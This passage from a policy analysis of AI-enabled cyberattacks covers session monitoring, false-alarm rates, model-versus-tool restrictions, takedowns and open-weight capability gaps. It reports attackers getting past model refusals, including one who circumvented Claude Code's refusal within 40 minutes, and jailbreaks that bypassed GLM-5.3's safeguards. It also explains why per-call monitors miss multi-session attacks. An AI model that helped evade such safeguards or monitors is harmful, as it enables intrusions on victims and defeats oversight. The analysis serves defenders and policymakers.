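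Some people lose access or never get it. *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes a user losing access one day after approval. OpenAI has since apologised for a verification error that led it to remove some people's access, though this user may have had a different problem. *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success* describes a user who passed the identity check but was still ineligible, and support staff could not find out why.

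Other exclusions are deliberate. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, and according to an earlier version of Anthropic's page, the company is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. An honest defender may be in an excluded region or belong to such an organisation.

### The pattern across a whole session

Suppose an agent lists the machines on a network, looks up a flaw in one of them, tests whether the flaw is real, logs in with an administrator's password and copies a database. Administrators do all of these things in an ordinary month, so a check that examines one call at a time is unlikely to stop any of them. But doing them in sequence on a stranger's network amounts to breaking in and stealing data. Linder and colleagues accept that their method, which judges single requests, is "necessary but not sufficient" for this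 reason, and cite the 2025 spying campaign as an example.

A better check covers the whole run. In the fraud and data-leak tests of their joint exercise, Seah and colleagues gave the judges the task, every tool call with its result, the agent's reasoning and its final answer. An agent failed if it carried out even part of a harmful task or refused a harmless one, so it could not earn a perfect score by refusing everything.

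The check also has to look for patterns that distinguish the worst accounts from the rest. Guru and colleagues found attempts to avoid detection in 84% of the 832 banned accounts they studied, so that behaviour did little to distinguish them. Only 54 of the accounts used the model to move between machines inside a network, and their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall. Anthropic is now developing signals for long autonomous runs and for tools that a model calls through MCP servers.

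However, every account in that study was already banned. Honest administrators also move between machines, but the data do not include them, so nobody can tell from the study how many false alarms the signal would cause.

A campaign can last for weeks and span hundreds of sessions. The harness in the 2025 campaign saved its progress so that work could resume, and a check that keeps no record of earlier sessions can't track such work. The developer has to link sessions by account, organisation or target, and keep enough of each to compare them. Even then, it sees only the activity on its own models. The attacker who breached the Mexican agencies used models from two companies, which could have connected the two parts of the attack only by sharing customers' records.

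Those records can be very sensitive, because a security team's session may contain passwords, private code and unfixed flaws. InternetUA notes that an unknown flaw can be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and that the security company Crowdfense runs its searches for flaws on its own machines to keep such material in-house. Hugging Face found the same advantage when it was forced to switch to an open-weight model, since no stolen credentials left its systems.

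Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the retained data in cloud storage that they control. A deployer could also store less, such as only the type, target and time of each action, and delete it after a fixed period. But a less detailed record makes it harder for a reviewer to clear an honest user after a false alarm.

### False alarms in a million sessions

When malicious sessions are rare, most of the alerts from even a good detector can be false. In a hypothetical example, a developer checks one million sessions, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are malicious. The detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, which gives 900 correct alerts and 9,990 false ones. Only about 8% of the alerts are correct. If the developer suspended an account for every alert, it would make about 11 wrongful suspensions for each correct one.

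Two additions would help. First, the developer could set aside alerts from security professionals who have passed an identity check. Suppose they account for 80% of the false alerts, because their work looks like hacking, but only 2% of the correct ones. Second, a human reviewer could read each flagged session. Suppose the reviewer confirms 90% of the malicious sessions and clears 95% of the honest ones.

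| Arrangement | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| With identity checks | 882 | 1,998 | 31% |
| With a second review | 810 | 500 | 62% |
| With both | 794 | 100 | 89% |

The second review and the identity checks each let some attackers through. With both in place, the developer acts on 106 fewer malicious sessions than the detector found. Reviewing 10,890 alerts at ten minutes each would also take 1,815 hours, which identity checks would cut to 480. These figures assume that the reviewer notices things the detector missed. A second model that reacts to the same suspicious words would help much less.

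False alarms also accumulate for people who use an agent every day. If each session independently has a 1% chance of a false alert, an honest user who runs 100 sessions has a 63% chance of at least one. An alert should therefore lead to a closer look, or a pause in the riskiest actions, before any ban.

### Choosing which part to restrict

Estimating how much the model and each tool contributed to a harm can help in deciding where to put a check. The best part to restrict is one scarce enough that the attacker can't easily replace it. Someone must also be able to withhold it, and losing it must make a real difference to that attacker.

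In the hypothetical attack on 40 companies, removing the specialised tools would have spared four of the amateur's victims, and forcing him to use an open-weight model would have spared five. The effects are similar, but the tools are already on too many computers to remove, while the developer can refuse him access to its model. Requiring an identity check for the model's advanced hacking abilities is therefore a better choice than trying to restrict the tools.

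The same check would prevent only one breach by the crew of experienced criminals, because they could hire specialists. The group behind the 2025 spying campaign relied on a harness that was hard to build, but nobody could withhold it because the group had built it. In the FortiGate campaign, the most useful restriction would have been a second login step on the victims' side.

When nobody orders an attack, what the agent can reach is usually the decisive factor, and the deployer controls it completely. The technician's company should therefore focus more on the list of targets and on permissions than on guessing whether she has bad intentions. A developer selling a powerful model to strangers has the opposite problem and has more need for identity checks and session monitoring. Restricting one factor may or may not lower the total harm, depending on how attackers respond.

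### A checklist for an outside reviewer

A reviewer should test these points on machines set aside for the purpose, instead of relying on the written policy.

1. Name the people or accidents that the rules are meant to stop, and the best alternative open to each attacker.
2. List every tool the agent can call. If one of them is a command line, include every program it can run.
3. Ask the agent to take a forbidden action and to contact an unlisted machine. Confirm that something other than the model's own refusal stops it.
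4. Check who can approve risky actions, whether former staff still have access, and how soon a stolen key would expire.
5. Run a harmless imitation of a long attack over several sessions, and see whether anyone notices the pattern.
6. Ask how many alerts there were, how many were correct, and which known incidents raised none.
7. Measure how often the system refuses honest security work, broken down by task. Cisco Talos advises organisations that depend on hosted models to track this themselves.
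8. Find out how long a wrongly blocked defender waits for an answer, and which other model the team would use during an attack.
9. Read a sample of the stored records. Check that they contain enough to investigate an incident, that few people can open them, and that someone deletes them on time.
10. Repeat the tests whenever the model, harness or tools change.

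## Comparing restrictions on tools with restrictions on models

The technician's company sets rules for one agent, but a legislator who restricts a tool or model restricts it for everyone, including defenders who rely on it and attackers who will look for a replacement. Evidence that a tool or model contributed much of the harm in past attacks is therefore not enough to justify restricting it.

### A formula for harm averted

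A rough estimate of a restriction's benefit needs four inputs:

harm averted = H × r × n − D

H is the yearly harm that attackers do through the model or tool, and r is the share of those attackers the restriction reaches. Of the attackers it reaches, n is the share who find no equal substitute. D is the defensive value lost, for example because honest testers find fewer flaws. If the result is negative, the restriction does more harm than good.

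Both shares should give more weight to attackers who do more damage. An attacker who settles for a worse substitute counts as a fraction of an attacker. With an open-weight model, the hypothetical amateur would have breached seven companies instead of 12, so he counts towards n as 5/12, or 0.42.

Here are two invented cases. In the first, beginners use a hosted model and free public tools to rob small businesses. A legislator could require the model's developer to check its customers' identities, or require download sites to remove the tools. In the second, experienced ransomware gangs use stolen copies of a commercial testing program, and AI mainly saves them time. The legislator could restrict the models, or help the program's owner act against the stolen copies. Amounts are in millions of dollars a year.

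| Attackers | Restriction | H | r | n | D | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | Model | 200 | 90% | 40% | 20 | 52 |
| Beginners | Tools | 200 | 10% | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| Gangs | Model | 100 | 60% | 20% | 10 | 2 |
| Gangs | Tool | 100 | 80% | 50% | 4 | 36 |

Restricting the model works much better against beginners than restricting the tools, because the developer can check nearly every customer, while the download sites can only stop people who don't have the tools yet. This result depends on n, the share of beginners without an equal substitute for the model. If a good open-weight model appears and n falls below about 14%, restricting the tools becomes the better choice. Below about 11%, restricting the model does more harm than good.

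Against the gangs, restricting the tool is better than restricting the models, because the program's owner can act against stolen copies without taking the program away from paying customers. This result depends on r. If the program were open source and the action reached fewer than 12% of the gangs, restricting the models would be slightly better.

A legislator who did both could not add the two results, because the same attacks use both the model and the tools. Nobody has measured all four inputs for a real restriction, and the available evidence mostly concerns one or two at a time.

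### The campaign against stolen copies of Cobalt Strike

The security company Fortra sells Cobalt Strike, a program that lets testers imitate an attacker inside a client's network. Criminals use cracked copies of old versions. Microsoft reports that hackers used such copies to try to infect roughly 1.5 million devices over a two-year period. The attackers who forced Ireland's health service offline in 2021 also used a cracked copy.

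Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group through which health organisations share security information, began a joint campaign against unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike in 2023. Police joined the campaign, and in July 2024 an operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency flagged 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries. The providers took down 593 of them. Fortra says the number of unauthorised copies seen in use fell by 80% in two years. The partners also seized more than 200 web domains and cut the average time between spotting a copy and removing it to less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. The main figures in The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* also come from Fortra.

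Harm may have fallen by less than the 80% fall in copies, because some criminals may have hidden their servers better and others may have moved to rivals such as Sliver, a free framework with similar functions that some attackers had already adopted before the campaign began. Fortra's figures do not measure that shift. The campaign is therefore good evidence that a program's owner can reach many of the people who misuse it, but weak evidence about how many of them found a substitute. Defenders probably lost little, since licensed customers kept the product.

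Bob Erdman of Fortra told ITPro that the company both stopped the distribution of copies and went after the servers behind live attacks. The first approach depends on ownership, so it would not work against a free scanner, which everybody has permission to copy. The second could also work against Sliver, because infected machines have to connect to a server that investigators may be able to find, but it would not work against a password cracker that the amateur runs at home.

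### Takedowns of DDoS-for-hire services

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website with traffic until it stops working. Services called booters sell these attacks to customers who need no skill. In December 2018 the FBI took down 15 booter websites. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) examined five months of traffic from a major internet exchange and two internet providers. It found only a temporary reduction in attack traffic, and one booter quickly resumed business under a new domain name.

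An international operation that began in December 2022 was larger and came in two waves. Vu, Collier and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing the Aftermath* that the first wave reduced the volume of attacks by 20 to 40% for six weeks at most, and that the second had no clear effect. The only significant reduction in the first wave was in attacks that use UDP, one of the internet's two main methods of sending data. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters themselves reported, survived both waves, and smaller newcomers made up for the services that had closed.

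These are poor results if the goal is fewer attacks, but the researchers also have another goal. In *Taking Down Booters* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2025), they argue that police should aim for a market that never feels stable, and that it would be a win if booters lost casual customers such as teenagers and gamers and kept only committed criminals. That seems reasonable, because casual customers are probably the least willing to look for a substitute.

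A booter resembles a hosted model more than a downloaded tool because it runs on servers, and all its customers lose access at once when those servers go offline. But booters are easy to set up, whereas only a few companies can build a leading model, so a customer banned from a leading model has fewer alternatives than one who loses access to a booter.

Freely copied code lasts much longer than either. Mirai, a program that took over internet-connected devices to launch DDoS attacks, spread in 2016, and its source code became public that year. *From Mirai to Gorilla*, by Weyns, Ferrero and colleagues, describes how its spin-offs grew into commercial attack services over the next decade. One of these, the Gorilla botnet, operated from autumn 2024 to summer 2025, long after Mirai's creators had pleaded guilty.

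### Published exploits and the GitHub dispute

Happe and colleagues write that security specialists have long disagreed about whether to publish exploits, which forces companies to act, or to warn the affected company privately and wait for a fix.

Attackers favour flaws with published exploits, but this does not prove that publication causes attacks, because researchers and attackers both prefer to work on widely used software. In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) made a more useful comparison between flaws that became fully public at once and flaws that went through a more limited disclosure process. Full disclosure made attacks start sooner and reach more of the possible targets, but did not change the total volume of attacks. Their study concerns information about flaws in general, so it is only indirect evidence about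 exploit code.

The disagreement intensified in March 2021, when GitHub removed an exploit that a researcher had posted for flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email server. Microsoft had released a fix, but attackers were breaking into the many servers that still lacked it. Critics suspected GitHub of protecting Microsoft, its owner, and pointed out that GitHub hosted exploits for other companies' products. GitHub then consulted the public and adopted its current rules.

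Restricting an exploit only during widespread abuse makes sense because exploits are most dangerous in the weeks before people install the fix. A scanner or an agent framework doesn't go out of date in the same way, so briefly delaying its publication would help defenders much less.

AI may also have reduced the value of withholding exploits. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes giving an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The fixes contained enough information for the model to work out the underlying flaws and build attacks on six Firefox releases without a published exploit, using about $1,000 of computing for each. The attacks let an attacker read files on a user's computer once the user loaded a web page.

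The time available to defenders also seems to be shrinking. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, cites data showing that the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours in April 2026. The recent figure is somewhat misleading because it can include only flaws that attackers have already exploited, and some flaws disclosed in 2026 will not be exploited until 2027 or later. Even so, a large part of the fall is probably real.

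### Why no attackers turned up on Fable or Mythos

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers in its cyber cases used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos-class models, and notes that safeguards greatly reduce how much these models can help an attacker.

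The safeguards may well have worked, but there are other explanations. For the first four of those nine months, Anthropic had not announced a Mythos-class model. Price may have mattered too, since IAPS puts the running costs of Mythos Preview at about five times those of Opus 4.6.

Many attackers may have had no use for a better model. Sanabria (2026), in *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index*, argues that opportunistic criminals don't need previously unknown flaws while years-old ones still work. He had not seen much evidence of attackers using AI to find new flaws, but at least one has done so. The Next Web reports that in May Google confirmed that a criminal had used a frontier model to find a way around two-factor authentication, then attacked before any defender knew of the flaw.

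Stolen keys may also have hidden some misuse. The report describes a market in stolen access to AI, and such a market lowers r for any restriction that relies on identity checks.

The same report describes many serious attacks that people carried out with Anthropic's other models. So even if the safeguards kept every attacker away from the strongest models, the finding would show that the restriction affected attackers, but not how much it reduced the harm they did. To estimate that reduction, Anthropic would have to identify people who tried to misuse Fable, failed, and turned to something else, and then estimate how much further they would have got with Fable.

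### The staged release of Mythos Preview

A staged release gives a model to defenders first. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and shared it only through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had comparable models. Given how much the programme spent, some of those vulnerabilities would have been found anyway. Finding a vulnerability also protects users only once someone has written a fix and they have installed it.

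The head start was also uneven. IAPS notes that the programme appeared to leave out the main makers of industrial control equipment, such as Siemens and Rockwell, whose products run power grids and water plants. These systems are also slow to update, and in a survey of 150 respondents that IAPS cites, only 15% of organisations installed fixes for them at least once a month. D was negative for the defenders inside the programme, because they gained from the arrangement, while for those outside it D was the value of the flaws they could have found with the model.

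In August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, in effect a very short staged release, and then let anyone download them. Z.ai presented the model as a tool for defenders and offered to scan the code of open-source projects, but Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged it would have no control over how people used or modified the published weights.

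Fasano and colleagues consider GLM-5.3 comparable to Mythos Preview because it can build complete exploits on its own. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this comparison. But The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a similar result from an independent evaluation by the safety nonprofit SaferAI, in which the previous version, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks.

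### Where banned users go

There is very little public evidence about what attackers do after a ban, partly because the developer can no longer observe them. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that users of Russian-language forums were discussing GLM-5.2 for hacking about a week after its release. This suggests interest in a substitute, but those users may never have had a Claude or ChatGPT account.

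Some attackers get past a model's restrictions and keep using it. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that Claude Code at first refused to do reconnaissance in the breach of the Mexican agencies. The attacker got around the refusal and was running a live attack within 40 minutes.

Open-weight substitutes for closed models can be cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a long attack on one of its simulated networks at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

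An attacker who cares mainly about avoiding refusals might even prefer a weaker open-weight model. Once he switches, the developer can no longer monitor him, so a ban can leave investigators without the logs that would have shown what he did next. The formula omits this loss, which could be large if only the developer was watching him.

Developers could learn more by comparing with each other the targets and malware of accounts they have banned. If the same unusual malware appeared on a second company's model a week after the first company's ban, the attacker had probably moved there. This method would miss the most important case, in which an attacker switches to an open-weight model on private machines.

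### How many months a model restriction buys

A restriction on a hosted model loses most of its effect once an equally capable open-weight model is available. In October, Lee and Barry (2026) estimated for Epoch AI that open-weight models were 6-7 months behind on its index of hacking ability (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives the scores behind the estimate.

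| Model | Release in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | August | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 162 |
| Mythos Preview | April | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | By October | 171 |

The closed models that GLM-5.3 most resembled were six to seven months old in October. But GLM-5.3 had been available since August, so the delay between those models and an open equivalent was closer to five months. No open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview on this index six months after its announcement, though Fasano and colleagues regard GLM-5.3 as comparable. A legislator's answer would depend on whether "equal" means the same score or the ability to build a complete exploit. Mantell and Stewart also caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

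AISI reached a similar estimate using a different method. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On simulated networks, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models from most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI warns that its result does not predict how soon open-weight models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

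Estimates of general ability can mislead when the concern is hacking. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind on 3 December, but his calculation is not specific to hacking.

The invented case of the beginners shows why the length of the gap matters. Suppose n stays at 40% for six months, then falls to 5% because a good open-weight model comes out. In the first six months, the restriction averts a net 100 × 0.9 × 0.4 − 10, or $26 million, of harm. After that, the result is 100 × 0.9 × 0.05 − 10, or −$5.5 million, which is a net loss. The legislator should therefore plan to review the restriction after six months, and probably to lift it.

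That conclusion applies to one model, but a developer that restricts each new model for its first six months would keep most attackers about six months behind the best defenders for as long as the gap lasts. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what defenders do with the time. An organisation that installs fixes every quarter gets two rounds in six months, while one that updates its control systems once a year may get none.

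### Models, tools or defence

Restricting models makes the most sense against attackers with little skill, who depend on the model most and are least able to replace it. The developer of a hosted model can also refuse requests, ban accounts and repair a safeguard after it fails. As AISI points out, the developer permanently loses those options once the weights are public.

Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, replies that such restrictions fall on the wrong people. Defenders could not use Mythos, while attackers could run a nearly equal model with nobody watching. He expects a black market to sell access to open-weight models and harnesses to run them in. This is a serious objection to broad restrictions that last for years, but a weaker one to restrictions that exempt verified defenders or cover only models well ahead of the open ones. An American law that instead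 restricted the release of open weights would not bind a Chinese company and could not recall copies that people already have.

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, doubts that the harm is as large as supporters of restriction assume. A few weeks earlier, he had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. More than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, he could see little public evidence that much had changed. A rush of critical vulnerability disclosures, which people called "Black October", then followed, along with reports of more hacks. Lambert largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it. He notes that an exploit is only one step in an attack, since someone who can compromise Firefox still has to get people to visit a website that delivers the exploit.

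Neither the quiet month nor the busy one is conclusive, because attackers may take longer than a month to adopt a new model, and a rise in disclosures can come from defenders finding flaws before criminals do. Figures on losses would be much better evidence.

The argument for restricting tools is strongest when the tool has an owner or depends on servers, as Cobalt Strike does. It also applies to some extent to agent frameworks, because an attacker can connect a framework to a different model after a ban. Happe and colleagues mention a 2026 case in which an open-source harness autonomously hacked Thailand's Ministry of Finance. Restricting one model would not stop the next user of that harness.

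But a legislator can't remove a popular free program from the computers that already have it, and a strong model can often write a replacement. In the Firefox experiment, GLM-5.3 built the exploits itself. Controls on tools can also obstruct ordinary security work. Researchers made this complaint after 2013 about the export controls on intrusion software. For freely copied code, r and n are therefore both likely to be low, while D may be high.

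Spending on defence avoids the problem of substitutes, because a second login step blocks a login with a stolen password whichever model or tool the attacker used. Suppose a $15 million programme protects half of the small businesses in the first invented case and stops 60% of the attacks on them. Its net benefit is 200 × 0.5 × 0.6 − 15, or $45 million a year, slightly less than the $52 million from restricting the model. If n falls to 5%, however, restricting the model costs society $11 million a year, while the defence programme is still worth $45 million.

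CSIS supports this approach because most attackers who use AI still rely on familiar methods and mainly gain speed. According to the figures it cites, 82% of the intrusions detected in 2025 involved no malware, and weak login and identity controls were a material factor in almost 90% of one security company's investigations. IAPS would add a version of Glasswing for industrial equipment and public money for open-source projects, which often can't afford to search their own code.

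Defenders may not be able to keep up, though. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) warns that the most capable AI is expensive to run. A company might not be able to afford to check all its systems with it, while an attacker pays only for the part he targets. Hospitals and public utilities also often can't take systems offline to install a fix. They would gain more from the layered defences that CSIS recommends, such as dividing a network into separate parts so that an attacker who gets into one machine cannot reach the rest.
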